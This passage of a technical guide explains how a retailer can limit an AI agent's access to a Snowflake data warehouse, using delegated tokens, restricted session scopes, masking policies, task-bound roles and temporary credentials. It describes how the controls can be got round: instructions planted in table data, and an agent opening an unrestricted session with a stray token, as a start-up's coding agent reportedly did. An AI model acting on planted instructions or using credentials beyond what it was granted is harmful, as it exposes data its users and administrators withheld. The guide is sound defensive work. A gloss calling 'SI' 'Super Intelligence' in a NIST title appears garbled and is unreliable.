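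NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, which it plans to use together in drafting a project description (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). *AI Identity* reports that both this project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

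The retailer doesn't have to wait for the missing standards if its agent connects directly to the database, because token exchange already covers one company with one authorization server and one agent. The standards matter more when agents from different companies pass work to each other.

### Choosing between the three arrangements

The retailer could also give each agent its own service account, a middle option between one shared account and access as the user. An agent that handles only returns might need 25 tables, so its account would have much narrower access than one that serves every department, and the log would show which agent ran each query. But the database still couldn't distinguish between the agent's users, so Ana could use the agent to read any of the 25 tables that she isn't allowed to read herself.

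Delegated access is the better choice when an agent answers people's questions, because it stops the agent from giving users anything they couldn't already read. A separate account suits scheduled jobs. It also suits an agent whose users should all see the same data, provided that every user may see everything the account can read. A single account for all agents and all users is convenient but has few other advantages.

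Delegated access falls short of zero standing privilege. The agent's token expires, but Ana's permission to read 60 tables stays in force all week, and the next token gives the agent the same access. If the agent's 50 weekly tasks each use a one-hour token and each user can read 60 tables, the agent's weekly exposure is 50 × 60 × 1 = 3,000 table-hours. That is far below the shared account's 67,200, but 60 times the 50 table-hours the tasks need.

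| | Shared account | Separate account for the returns agent | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables open during Ana's question | 400 | 25 | 60 |
| Tables Ana gains through the agent | 340 | Any of the 25 she can't read herself | 0 |
| Agent's table-hours a week | 67,200 | 4,200 | 3,000 |
| Identity that row policies check | The shared account | The returns agent | Ana |
| Name in the database log | The shared account | The returns agent | Ana, sometimes with the agent |
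| Jobs with no user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connection pooling | Simple | Simple within each agent | Depends on the database |
| Shared cache of results | Yes | Yes, within each agent | Unsafe unless users' permissions match |
| What a thief gets from one stolen credential | 400 tables until somebody revokes it | 25 tables until somebody revokes it | Up to 60 tables until the token expires |

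## Limiting an agent to less than its user may do

With delegated access, an agent can do anything its user can. Ana may read 60 tables, including 25 that administrators have not approved for AI, and her agent can read those 25 too. Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, tested this with a role that could write to a mock production database. Snowflake's coding assistant, CoCo (Cortex Code), successfully ran all seven SQL statements under that role, including one that added a row to a production table and one that created a new table beside it.

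A *privilege ceiling* limits what the agent can do with Ana's role without changing the role itself. Administrators could instead revoke Ana's access to the 25 tables, but she needs them for her own work. They could also create a second, narrower role for her to use with the agent, but they would have to keep the two roles in sync, and the agent might switch back to the wider one.

### Intersecting three sets of privileges

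A ceiling is a set of privileges that an agent may use if its user also has them. A further restriction can apply to one task, or the user can set one. The agent gets only the privileges that appear in every set:

effective privileges = user's privileges ∩ administrator's ceiling ∩ task or user restriction

Ana's privileges cover 60 tables, and the ceiling covers the 150 approved for AI. The agent can read only the 35 tables in both sets. It cannot read the other 115 approved tables, because an intersection can only remove privileges. If the agent's software also restricts this task to returns, order lines, products and stores, the agent can read only those four tables.

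| Limits on the agent | Tables it can read | Table-hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's privileges | 60 | 3,000 |
| Ana's privileges and the ceiling | 35 | 1,750 |
| Ana's privileges, the ceiling and a task restriction | 4 | 200 |

The last column assumes 50 tasks a week, one-hour tokens and users with about as much access as Ana.

A ceiling makes more difference for users with more access. The head of data may read and delete all 400 tables. If the ceiling allows agents only to read the 150 approved tables, that person's agent can't read the other 250 or delete any.

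If the ceiling is missing, the agent keeps working without any error. The formula has one fewer set, so Ana's agent can access 60 tables again. Two of the gaps in Snowflake's version work this way.

### How Snowflake recognises an agent

Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes the limit on an agent, called a Restricted Session Scope, as a list of the operations the agent may perform and the databases, schemas or objects it may perform them on. Snowflake refuses anything not on the list.

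Scopes set by administrators became generally available on 3 September 2026, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). Scopes that users set for themselves followed on 14 September, according to Snowflake's *Server releases and feature updates earlier in 2026* (2026).

The ceiling applies to Ana's agent but not to Ana, so Snowflake has to tell their queries apart even though both run under her name. The SQL is no help, because either of them could have written it. Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains that Snowflake goes by how the client connects and proves its identity. It treats a session as an agent's in these cases:

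- The user works through one of Snowflake's own agents, such as CoCo.
- The client connects through the MCP server that Snowflake runs.
- The client uses OAuth, and an administrator has marked that client with `IS_AGENTIC = TRUE`.
- The client uses a token from a token exchange that names an agent as the actor.
- The session belongs to a `SERVICE_AGENT` user.

The retailer's chat assistant connects through Snowflake's MCP server, so nobody has to configure anything. If the retailer built its own tool on OAuth instead, an administrator would have to set the `IS_AGENTIC` flag.

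`SERVICE_AGENT` users are for agents that don't act on behalf of a specific person, such as the one that writes the 3 a.m. stock report. They became generally available on 23 July, according to Snowflake's *SERVICE_AGENT user type (General availability)* (2026). A `SERVICE_AGENT` user works much like a service account, except that Snowflake treats all its sessions as an agent's. It can log in through *workload identity federation*, in which the platform running the agent confirms the agent's identity, so the retailer doesn't have to store a password.

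Snowflake checks whether an agent is acting each time an action is taken, not only at login. If a user starts using an agent partway through a session, the agent's permission limit applies to what the agent does but not to the queries the user types.

### Attaching a scope to an account, a chat or a token

An administrator can put a scope in a *session policy*, a group of settings that also includes idle timeouts, and attach the policy to the whole account or to particular users. The scope, which is the administrator's ceiling in the formula, then applies whenever Snowflake recognises an agent.

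A user can restrict a single CoCo chat to read-only access or to certain roles. In the command-line version, Ana would type `/guardrails`. This is useful before a risky job, but only if she remembers. She can also choose only roles that administrators granted to her directly. She has `returns_reader` through `merchandising`, so she couldn't pick it to limit a chat to the returns data.

An application can attach a scope to the delegated token it obtains for one task. Snowflake applies that scope to every session started with the token, whether or not it recognises that an agent is involved. The scope format allows privileges on individually named objects, so a token for Ana's question could presumably be limited to four tables, although Snowflake's examples name only MCP servers. Nobody would have to create a role for the task or delete one afterwards. Snowflake documents these tokens, but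 its 2026 release notes up to 4 December don't announce them, so the retailer should confirm that its account supports them before relying on them.

The application chooses the token's scope, so a bug or break-in could produce a token with a very wide scope. Snowflake suggests that an administrator also set an upper limit in a session policy, which the application can't loosen. When both apply to an agent's session, the agent can do only what the token and the policy both allow.

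### Why an agent cannot loosen its own scope

If any SQL statement in the agent's session could remove the scope, a planted instruction could make the agent run it. Snowflake therefore blocks attempts to change, remove or widen an active scope from inside the session. CoCo users can switch to another scope, but they have to start a new chat to relax or clear the restriction.

Kawabata tested a similar rule for roles, using a scope that blocked three administrator roles and turned off role switching altogether. CoCo asks the user to confirm before it switches roles, and Kawabata pressed "Allow" every time. Snowflake still refused every switch, including one to an ordinary role that was not on the blocked list, so the limit doesn't depend on the user denying the request.

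Administrators can still edit a named scope from a session that the scope doesn't govern. According to Snowflake, the change takes effect at the next request, even in sessions that are already open. But Kawabata wrote in September that such changes did not take effect in open conversations. An administrator who narrows a scope during an attack should therefore check that the change has taken effect in open sessions, or end those sessions.

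### A scope that reads production and writes to a sandbox

Suppose the retailer keeps the 150 approved tables in a schema of their own and gives agents a separate database, a *sandbox*, for saving intermediate results. This code creates a scope, puts it in a session policy and attaches the policy to the whole account:

```sql
CREATE RESTRICTED SESSION SCOPE admin.security.agent_limits AS $$
privilege_scopes:
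  allowed_privileges:
    - privileges: [data read]
      schemas: [prod.ai_approved]
    - privileges: [data read, data write]
      databases: [agent_sandbox]
    - privileges: [usage]
      named_objects:
        - type: mcp server
          names: [prod.tools.warehouse_mcp]
role_scopes:
  allow_role_switching: false
$$;

CREATE SESSION POLICY admin.security.agent_sessions
  AGENT_RESTRICTED_SESSION_SCOPE = 'ADMIN.SECURITY.AGENT_LIMITS';

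ALTER ACCOUNT SET SESSION POLICY admin.security.agent_sessions;
```

The first entry lets an agent read the approved tables if its user can. The second lets it read and write in the sandbox. That entry includes `data read` because updating or deleting rows requires reading them first. The third lets the chat assistant use the retailer's MCP server. The last setting keeps the session in the role it started with.

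The approved tables need a separate schema because `data read` applies to a whole account, database or schema. If the payroll table were in the same schema, this scope would not keep the agent out of it. Administrators also have to be careful about what they add to the schema later, because an agent can read any new table there that its user can read.

Kawabata ran the same statements through CoCo and in a *worksheet*, where people type SQL themselves, with the same user and the same role. The role could do everything in this table, and the scope resembled the retailer's but also allowed functions and procedures:

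| Operation | In a worksheet | Through CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Read a production table | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a row to a production table | Allowed | Refused |
| Create a table in production | Allowed | Refused |
| Add a row to a sandbox table | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create a table in the sandbox | Allowed | Refused |
| Run a function or procedure | Allowed | Allowed |

CoCo could not create a table in the sandbox because `data write` covers only the rows of existing tables. Adding `object management` for the sandbox fixed this without expanding CoCo's access to production. The retailer's agent would need the same permission if it saves results in new tables.

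The refusals included the scope, the table and the missing kind of access. This is more useful to an agent than Snowflake's usual message, which doesn't show whether the table exists. The agent can tell Ana that its own limits caused the refusal, and stop trying other spellings of the table's name.

If Ana's agent copies data on returns into a shared sandbox, a colleague with access to the sandbox may be able to read rows that a row policy would have hidden in the original table. Snowflake lets a scope refer to a user's personal database as `USER$`, which would keep each user's copies separate. But when Kawabata tried to create a table in a personal database in September, Snowflake responded that this was not yet possible.

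The scope also doesn't limit computing power, because Snowflake always lets an agent use the compute clusters its user can use. An attack that makes the agent run an enormous join would still work.

### Hiding columns from agents

The ceiling can open the returns table to the agent, but Ana may need to see customers' email addresses in that table when the agent doesn't. A masking policy can check whether an agent is running the query:

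```sql
CREATE MASKING POLICY hide_from_agents
  AS (val VARCHAR) RETURNS VARCHAR ->
  CASE WHEN SYS_CONTEXT('SNOWFLAKE$CURRENT',
                        'IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED')::BOOLEAN
       THEN NULL ELSE val END;

ALTER TABLE returns MODIFY COLUMN customer_email
  SET MASKING POLICY hide_from_agents;
```

According to Snowflake's *IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED (SYS_CONTEXT function)*, a 2026 update changes the function's return value from the text `'TRUE'` or `'FALSE'` to a Boolean. The cast to `BOOLEAN` works before and after the update.

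Kawabata combined a mask like this with the production scope. Through CoCo, the user saw email addresses with the part before the @ sign starred out and could not add a row. In the worksheet, the same user saw the full addresses and could add a row.

The retailer could put the same mask on the column that holds customers' replies, which would also protect against prompt injection. Ana's question about product categories doesn't require the replies, and if the agent receives only NULL, an instruction planted in that column never enters the model's context. The agent then couldn't summarise customers' complaints, but a separate agent with no access to sensitive data could.

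Other kinds of policy can use the same check. *Protecting Your Data While Leveraging Agentic Queries in Snowflake*, by the consultancy Aimpoint Digital, demonstrates several on a table of invented patient records. A row access policy shows agents only the rows marked as safe for them, and an aggregation policy requires an agent's query to combine a minimum number of records. A minimum group size would stop the agent from reporting the average salary at a store with one employee. It wouldn't by itself stop someone from working out that salary by subtracting one total from another, because both totals cover many people.

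These policies can give Ana and her agent different results from the same SQL. If the agent counts returns per customer by email address, it gets a single group, because it sees every address as NULL. Ana may paste the query into a worksheet to check it and get thousands of groups. The agent's instructions should therefore list the masked columns.

### Which agent ran the query

Snowflake's logs can now separate the agent's queries from Ana's. In late July, the query log gained a column for the type of agent behind each query, according to Snowflake's *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views* (2026). The value is `CORTEX_AGENT` for a named agent built in Snowflake, `CORTEX_LITE_AGENT` for a temporary one such as CoCo, and `EXTERNAL_AGENT` for a third-party agent. If the retailer's own tool connects through a marked OAuth client, its queries appear with Ana as the user and `EXTERNAL_AGENT`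 as the type.

A second log records which tables and columns each query touched. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a new column in that log, `agents_info`, which lists the whole chain of agents, starting with the one closest to the data. An investigator can use it to see whether one agent passed the work to another.

For third-party agents, however, `agents_info` gives only the type and leaves the name and ID empty. If Ana uses three outside agents, these columns can't show which of them read the payroll table. The retailer can give each agent that works alone its own `SERVICE_AGENT` user, so the username identifies it. For agents that act as Ana, the retailer's software would have to record which agent sent each query.

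### Blocked roles and inherited privileges

A scope can block roles by name, but an agent can still get a blocked role's privileges through another role that inherits them. Suppose the retailer blocks `payroll_reader` for agents, but an old grant gives that role's privileges to `regional_manager`. When a regional manager uses the agent, the session runs as `regional_manager`, which isn't blocked, so the agent can read the payroll table.

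The simplest fix is to limit the data instead of the roles. The retailer's scope allows only the approved schema and the sandbox, so it keeps the agent out of payroll no matter how the manager's role gained access to it. If the retailer also has to control roles, it can replace the blocked list with `allowed_roles`, which names the only roles an agent may start in, and check what each of them inherits. It can do most of this checking with the command `SHOW GRANTS TO ROLE regional_manager INCLUDE HIERARCHY`. According to Snowflake's *All release notes*, the `INCLUDE HIERARCHY` option lists the privileges of every role that `regional_manager` contains and has been generally available since 16 November.

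The same problem affects administrator roles. Blocking `ACCOUNTADMIN`, Snowflake's most powerful role, doesn't block a custom role that inherits it, so Kawabata advises listing such roles by name too.

### Procedures that write despite a read-only scope

A *stored procedure* is a program saved in the database that users can run with a single command. Snowflake's *Restricted caller's rights* describes two ways to run one. With *caller's rights*, the procedure can do only what the person running it can do. With *owner's rights*, it uses the privileges of the role that owns it.

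Suppose the retailer has an owner's-rights procedure that closes old returns by updating the returns table. An agent with a read-only scope can't update that table directly, but if the scope lets it run procedures, it can update the table by calling this one. The procedure is a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

Snowflake warns about this in its description of `SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ_PROGRAM_USAGE`, one of three ready-made scopes. But Snowflake's sample scope for keeping production read-only also lets agents run programs across the whole account, so it should have the same gap. Kawabata's production scope had it too, but the test could not reveal it because the procedure used ran with caller's rights.

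The retailer's scope closes the gap by leaving out `program usage`, the permission to run functions and procedures. If an agent needs a particular procedure, a programmer can rewrite it to run with *restricted caller's rights*. The procedure can then use only the caller's privileges that an administrator has expressly allowed it.

The other two ready-made scopes, `SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ` and `SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ_WITH_AI`, also exclude stored procedures. Snowflake's summary of `SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ_WITH_AI` includes user-defined functions, but its full definition doesn't, and Snowflake refused to run one when Kawabata tried. All three scopes cover the whole account. They limit what an agent can do but not which tables it can read, so Ana's agent could still read all 60.

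### A policy for one user replaces the account's policy

If an administrator attaches a session policy to Ana, Snowflake ignores the account's entire session policy for her. This lets an administrator set a different limit for one user, but it can also remove the limit by accident. Suppose Snowflake keeps logging Ana out, so an administrator gives her a session policy with a longer timeout. That policy contains no scope, so her agent can again access 60 tables instead of 35.

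Each policy for an individual user should therefore refer to the same named scope as the account's policy, unless the retailer wants an exception. Administrators can look for missing scopes with the function `POLICY_REFERENCES`, which lists the policies attached to a given user. The agent's software can also check for itself at the start of each session:

```sql
SELECT SYS_CONTEXT('SNOWFLAKE$SESSION',
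                   'ACTIVE_RESTRICTED_SESSION_SCOPES');
```

This returns the active scope. If the result is empty or is the wrong scope, the software should stop before the model sends its first query.

### Agents that Snowflake takes for people

An agent can also connect through Snowflake's programming interfaces with an ordinary key or access token. Snowflake currently doesn't recognise it as an agent unless it uses the managed MCP server or a `SERVICE_AGENT` user. Without that recognition, the session policy's ceiling doesn't apply, `hide_from_agents` shows the real email addresses, and the query log leaves the agent's type blank, as it would for a person.

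This is probably the most serious of the four gaps, because connecting this way is easy. An analyst who writes a small agent will probably give it the access token from an existing script. An approved agent could also connect this way by picking up a stray token, as the start-up's coding agent did in April. If the retailer's agent can run Python and finds Ana's access token on her laptop, it can open a second session with no ceiling. The rule against loosening a scope from inside a session doesn't prevent that.

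To close the gap, the retailer needs to move every agent it knows about to a connection that Snowflake recognises. An agent that acts for a user should connect through a marked OAuth client or with a delegated token, and one that works alone should connect as a `SERVICE_AGENT` user. Each agent's software should call `IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED` when it connects and stop if it returns false. OAuth also lets a client request a token that works with only one role, according to Snowflake's instructions for custom clients.

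Unknown agents are harder to deal with. The retailer can stop issuing keys and access tokens to people who don't need them, and delete old ones. It can also search the query log for sessions that have no agent type but don't look like a person's work, such as 40 exploratory queries in two minutes, though ordinary scripts will cause some false alarms.

### Ceilings in Databricks and BigQuery

Databricks' read-only scope, `sql:restricted-query`, limits the operations an app can perform. An app that acts for Ana under this scope can't delete anything, but it can still read all 60 of her tables.

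To limit the tables as well, the retailer can work out the intersection in advance and set it up as ordinary grants. This works in any warehouse that can grant access table by table, including BigQuery and Databricks. For each department, an administrator creates a service account for the agent and lets it read only the approved tables that everyone in the department may read. If everyone in Ana's department has the same access as Ana, that account can read 35 tables.

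The grants give the same results as a built-in ceiling only on the day the administrator writes them. If Ana's department loses access to a table, the agent keeps its access until somebody updates the account, so the retailer would need a program that recalculates the overlap at least daily. As with any service account, Ana's name doesn't reach the database, so the retailer would have to replace her row policy with a regional filter that suits the whole department.

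## Database users and roles created for one task

A ceiling limits privileges that already exist. The retailer could also create the privileges when Ana asks her question and delete them once she has her answer. A *task-bound role* is a database role that exists for one task and has only the privileges that task needs. Between tasks, the agent has no account in the warehouse, so there is no password or key to steal.

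A separate trusted service, called a *credential broker*, has to create and delete these roles. It issues temporary credentials or uses them on the agent's behalf.

### From request to log entry

The chat assistant's software first sends the broker a request with Ana's token, the names of the four tables, the operation (reading) and a time limit of 20 minutes, to allow some extra time for a 15-minute task. The broker shouldn't trust the choice of tables, because a planted instruction may have influenced it.

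The broker then checks the request with ordinary code. Ana's token must be genuine, her roles must allow her to read all four tables, and all four must be among the 150 approved for AI. The broker can grant access to tables that Ana can't read, so the check on her roles keeps it from becoming another confused deputy. If any check fails, the broker rejects the request and creates nothing.

If the request passes, the broker creates the role. It numbers every task, so no two roles ever share a name:

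```sql
CREATE ROLE task_8841;
GRANT USAGE ON DATABASE prod TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA prod.ai_approved TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT USAGE ON WAREHOUSE agent_compute TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE prod.ai_approved.returns TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE prod.ai_approved.order_lines TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE prod.ai_approved.products TO ROLE task_8841;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE prod.ai_approved.stores TO ROLE task_8841;
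```

In Snowflake, a `WAREHOUSE` is a compute cluster. The role can read these four tables and anything administrators have granted to `PUBLIC`, a role that every Snowflake user has. The retailer should therefore not give `PUBLIC` access to business data.

Next, the broker generates a *key pair*. The agent's software will sign in with the private key, and Snowflake will check the signature with the public key. The broker then creates a user for the task:

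```sql
INSERT INTO analyst_regions (analyst, region)
  SELECT 'AGENT_8841', region
  FROM analyst_regions WHERE analyst = 'ANA';

CREATE USER agent_8841
  TYPE = SERVICE_AGENT
  RSA_PUBLIC_KEY = '<public key>'
  DEFAULT_ROLE = task_8841
  DEFAULT_SECONDARY_ROLES = ()
  DEFAULT_WAREHOUSE = agent_compute
  DEFAULT_NAMESPACE = prod.ai_approved
  DAYS_TO_EXPIRY = 1;

ALTER USER agent_8841
  SET SESSION POLICY admin.security.task_sessions;
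GRANT ROLE task_8841 TO USER agent_8841;
```

The first statement copies Ana's regions to the new user because her row policy would otherwise hide every return from that user. The `SERVICE_AGENT` type makes Snowflake apply the agent ceiling and masks. According to Snowflake's *CREATE USER*, `DAYS_TO_EXPIRY` stops a user from logging in after a set number of whole days. It can't enforce a 20-minute limit, but it still blocks later logins if the broker fails to delete the user.

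The session policy, which an administrator creates once for all tasks, ends each session after 20 minutes. It must also name the agent ceiling, because a user's policy replaces the account's:

```sql
CREATE SESSION POLICY admin.security.task_sessions
  SESSION_MAX_LIFESPAN_MINS = 20
  AGENT_RESTRICTED_SESSION_SCOPE = 'ADMIN.SECURITY.AGENT_LIMITS';
```

The broker grants the role to the user last. If an earlier statement fails, the half-finished user can't read any of the tables.

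The broker gives the private key to the agent's SQL tool, which keeps it out of the model's context. The agent can now look for the categories behind the rise in returns:

```sql
SELECT p.category,
       DATE_TRUNC('month', r.returned_on) AS return_month,
       COUNT(*) AS items_returned
FROM returns r
JOIN order_lines o ON o.order_line_id = r.order_line_id
JOIN products p ON p.product_id = o.product_id
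JOIN stores s ON s.store_id = r.store_id
WHERE s.region = 'North'
  AND r.returned_on >= '2026-10-01'
  AND r.returned_on < '2026-12-01'
GROUP BY 1, 2;
```

When the task ends or its time runs out, the broker removes everything it created:

```sql
ALTER USER agent_8841 SET DISABLED = TRUE;
DROP ROLE task_8841;
DROP USER agent_8841;
DELETE FROM analyst_regions WHERE analyst = 'AGENT_8841';
```

Disabling the user should come before dropping the role. According to Snowflake's *ALTER USER*, disabling a user aborts all of that user's running queries and blocks new logins. Dropping the role then revokes all its grants. According to Snowflake's *DROP ROLE*, anything the role owned passes to the role that ran the command. Task 8841 can't create tables, but if other tasks can, the broker will gradually come to own everything they leave behind.

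Finally, the broker writes a log entry with the task number, Ana's name, the four tables, the times of creation and removal, and whether each removal statement succeeded.

The retailer could also skip the temporary user and grant `task_8841` to Ana for 20 minutes. The agent would connect as Ana, with a token that works only with that role. Her row policy would work unchanged, and the database log would show her name. However, the broker would need another way to end the agent's session, because disabling Ana's account would lock her out and abort her own queries.

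### The credential, the grant and the role

Vendors use "temporary access" to mean several things. The credential, the grant that gives the agent a role, and the role itself can each be temporary while the others stay in place.

| Arrangement | Credential | Agent's grant | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service account | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |
| Service account with an expiring token | Temporary | Permanent | Permanent |
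| Existing role granted on request | Either | Temporary | Permanent |
| Vault's Snowflake example | Temporary | Temporary | Permanent |
| Task-bound role | Temporary | Temporary | Temporary |

In the second arrangement, the token expires but the account keeps its privileges. Snowflake's *ALTER USER … ADD PROGRAMMATIC ACCESS TOKEN (PAT)* describes one such token, which lasts 15 days by default, with a minimum of one day. An administrator can restrict the token to a single role, which the user must already have.

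PostgreSQL's `VALID UNTIL` setting applies only to a user's password, although it looks like an expiry date for the user. After that date, the user still exists, keeps its privileges and can log in by any method that doesn't need a password.

### How HashiCorp Vault creates temporary Snowflake users

Vault, a program from the company HashiCorp, stores credentials and issues temporary ones. To use it with Snowflake, an administrator writes a template with the SQL for creating a user and the SQL for removing it. HashiCorp calls this template a role, but it is separate from Snowflake's roles. HashiCorp's *Snowflake database secrets engine* includes an example that would look like this for an agent that handles returns:

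```text
Creation:
  CREATE USER {{name}}
    DEFAULT_ROLE = returns_agent
    DAYS_TO_EXPIRY = {{expiration}}
    RSA_PUBLIC_KEY = '{{public_key}}';
  GRANT ROLE returns_agent TO USER {{name}};

Revocation:
  DROP USER IF EXISTS {{name}};

Default lifetime: 1 hour
Maximum lifetime: 24 hours
```

When the agent's software requests a credential, Vault generates a key pair and a username, fills in the template and runs the SQL. It returns the private key and a *lease*, a record of when the credential expires. The lease in HashiCorp's example lasts an hour, and the software can renew it for up to 24 hours. Vault drops the user when the lease ends.

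Vault creates a new database user for each task, but the role it grants that user, `returns_agent`, must already exist. If that role can read all 25 tables a returns agent might need, an instruction planted in a customer's reply could get the agent to read any of them during Ana's task, which needs only four. The role keeps its access after Vault drops the user, so the next user granted the role can also read all 25 tables.

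A template could also create a role, but according to HashiCorp's *Snowflake database plugin HTTP API*, Vault can fill in only a few values, such as the username, key and expiry, and not table names. The retailer would therefore need a template for every set of tables, and the 35 tables open to Ana's agent make 52,360 different sets of four. The retailer's software could instead write a new template for each task, but a template can contain any SQL, so anyone who took over that software could run any SQL with Vault's own privileges. The template would also have to delete the role, because Vault's default removal statement drops only the user.

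Vault used to issue passwords for Snowflake. HashiCorp added key pairs because Snowflake planned to end password logins in November 2025, and it now lists passwords as deprecated. Snowflake's documentation still describes an older type of service user that can log in with a password, though Snowflake is phasing that type out. With a key pair, the database stores only the public key, which can't be used to log in. But the agent's software holds the private key, and anyone who copies it can log in until Vault drops the user.

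### Does an existing role count as a standing privilege?

Vault's example does not meet the definition in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)* (Flaster, 2024), a Cloud Security Alliance article that criticises most vendors' claims. Flaster requires that "no privileged roles or accounts exist that an attacker could compromise". The company must create new permissions for each use and delete them afterwards. He considers lending someone an existing role to be only just-in-time access, though he agrees that this reduces risk.

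Flaster's reason is that an attacker who breaks into a company's identity system, or into a role that can change permissions, can use any existing powerful role without going through the approval process. He wrote the article for CyberArk, which says it can meet his definition and benefits from one that rules out most vendors.

The argument for deleting unused roles is weaker than it looks in a data warehouse. An attacker who can change permissions in Snowflake could take over `returns_agent`, but if that role had been deleted, the attacker could create a new one and grant it access to the payroll table with a few lines of SQL.

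Supporters of a looser definition care about what access the agent has between tasks. hoop.dev's *Just-in-time access for AI agents on BigQuery*, a post by another vendor, describes just-in-time access as giving the agent no permanent rights to the data. Vault's example meets that test, because a role that no user holds gives nobody access. A lasting role is also more practical to review, since an administrator can check `returns_agent` carefully once, while nobody is likely to review 50 new roles a week.

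A better argument for deleting roles is that they tend to gain privileges over time. `returns_agent` already covers more than Ana's four tables and, like the shared account, will tend to cover more. `task_8841` exists for at most 20 minutes, so it has little time to gain extra privileges.

The strict definition is also hard to meet. Flaster himself points out that nobody can delete an AWS customer's root account, and that many companies needed permanent emergency accounts to recover from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The broker needs lasting privileges too. It doesn't matter what the retailer calls Vault's example, as long as the retailer knows that the agent can read 25 tables during a task and none afterwards.

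### Expired credentials and open sessions

A database checks a credential when somebody logs in. Depending on the database, the session and any query already running may continue after the credential expires.

**Snowflake.** According to Snowflake, an active session lasts indefinitely by default, and an idle one opened by a program lasts four hours. A thief who logs in during the last minute of a one-hour credential could therefore keep the session active for days if nothing else ended it. Vault's example ends access by dropping the user, but Snowflake doesn't document what *DROP USER* does to open sessions or running queries. It does document what disabling a user does to them, so the retailer should disable the user first, and could add that statement to Vault's removal SQL.

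Dropping the role should also stop the agent, because this interrupts sessions that were using it as their primary role, according to Snowflake's *DROP ROLE command*. Vault's example doesn't drop the role, so it lacks this second protection. The 20-minute session limit is a third protection. When Snowflake closes a session, it also ends that session's queries, usually within a few minutes.

According to Snowflake's *Security integrations*, when an administrator deleted the OAuth connection that an application used to log in, the application's open sessions kept working until they expired. A pending change closes each such session at its next request.

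In PostgreSQL, deleting a user does not end that user's sessions. Kravtsov (2022), in *Re: BUG #17487*, discussed a system of temporary credentials much like Vault's. Each temporary user switched to a permanent role on connecting. After the system deleted the user, ordinary queries in the open session still worked. Kravtsov noticed only because queries that PostgreSQL split between several processes failed. Tom Lane, a leading PostgreSQL developer, replied that this probably wasn't a bug. He said nobody should rely on being able to delete a user who is still connected, and that a proper fix would block the deletion.

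An earlier discussion shows why it helps if the privileges disappear too. In *Show dropped users' backends in pg_stat_activity*, Saarenmaa (2016) explained that an administrator has to remove a user's grants before deleting the user. The user's open session can then do little that is new, except on tables open to everyone. But a transaction already in progress can keep writing data and holding locks that block other people. At the time, these sessions didn't appear in PostgreSQL's main list of activity. The developers fixed the list but still let the sessions continue. One of them, Stephen Frost, recommended blocking new logins, ending the existing sessions, and then deleting the user.

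**BigQuery.** Google Cloud manages identities and permissions for BigQuery outside the database, and programs connect with access tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, tokens for service accounts and agent identities can't be revoked. Both normally last an hour. An application can restrict a token to particular data, but only to files in Cloud Storage, so the retailer can't use this method to limit a token to four tables.

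Vault can't always shorten the one-hour lifetime of a Google Cloud access token. HashiCorp's *Vault GCP secrets Access Tokens 60 minute TTL* describes an administrator who set a five-minute lifetime and still received a token with 59 minutes and 58 seconds left. Vault creates no lease for these tokens, so it can't revoke them. A broker run by the retailer could use a separate Google method that can issue service account tokens for as little as five minutes.

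The retailer can still remove the permission behind the token, so that the token identifies the agent but no longer gives it access to the data. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an ordinary policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect, but can take seven minutes or longer. Changing a group's membership can take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. The page doesn't explain what happens to a query that is already running, so the broker should cancel it explicitly.

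| Database and action | New logins or tokens | Open access | Running queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, disable the user | Blocked | No new queries | Aborted |
| PostgreSQL, delete the user | Blocked | Session stays open | Continue |
| BigQuery, remove the permission | Old token still proves identity | Usually ends in about two minutes | Cancel separately |

Other analytics databases have the same problem. In Exasol, for example, a deleted user's existing sessions stay active until an administrator ends them, according to Exasol's *DROP USER* documentation.

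### When removal fails

The broker needs a working connection to the database to delete a user, so if the network is down when a lease ends, the user stays in the database. Since version 1.8, Vault tries six times and then marks the lease as irrevocable, according to HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*. After that, it stops trying, so somebody has to notice the mark and fix the problem.

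An administrator can force Vault to delete a lease it has failed to revoke, but HashiCorp warns that this removes Vault's record even if the user isn't deleted from the database. The user then remains in the database, and Vault has no record that it should have been deleted. In *Dynamic database leases not expiring*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, an administrator describes about 12 temporary users in Amazon's Redshift warehouse that had outlived their leases. Forcing the revocation cleared them from Vault but left all of them in Redshift.

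Deleting a temporary user sometimes fails. HashiCorp's *Vault Dynamic MySQL User Revocation Failure Operation DROP USER failed* describes a temporary user who had created a scheduled job. MySQL would not delete the user while the job depended on it, so an administrator first had to assign the job to another user. An agent with read-only access is unlikely to cause this problem, which is another reason to withhold permission to create database objects.

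The retailer should therefore run a separate clean-up job every few minutes. It would find users and roles whose names begin with `AGENT_` or `TASK_` and remove any that don't belong to a task on the broker's current list. If the job runs inside Snowflake, it doesn't need a credential outside the database and will still work when the broker is offline. The one-day expiry on each user is a weaker backup because it blocks logins but doesn't delete anything, and roles have no expiry date.

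### The broker's own privileges

The broker needs its own privileges to create users and grant them access to tables, and these must be standing privileges because a request can arrive at any time. HashiCorp tells customers to give Vault a Snowflake user with `ACCOUNTADMIN` privileges. That user can give itself access to all 400 tables, delete them, or create accounts for an attacker to use later. The broker's permanent credential is therefore even more powerful than the one the retailer took away from the agent.

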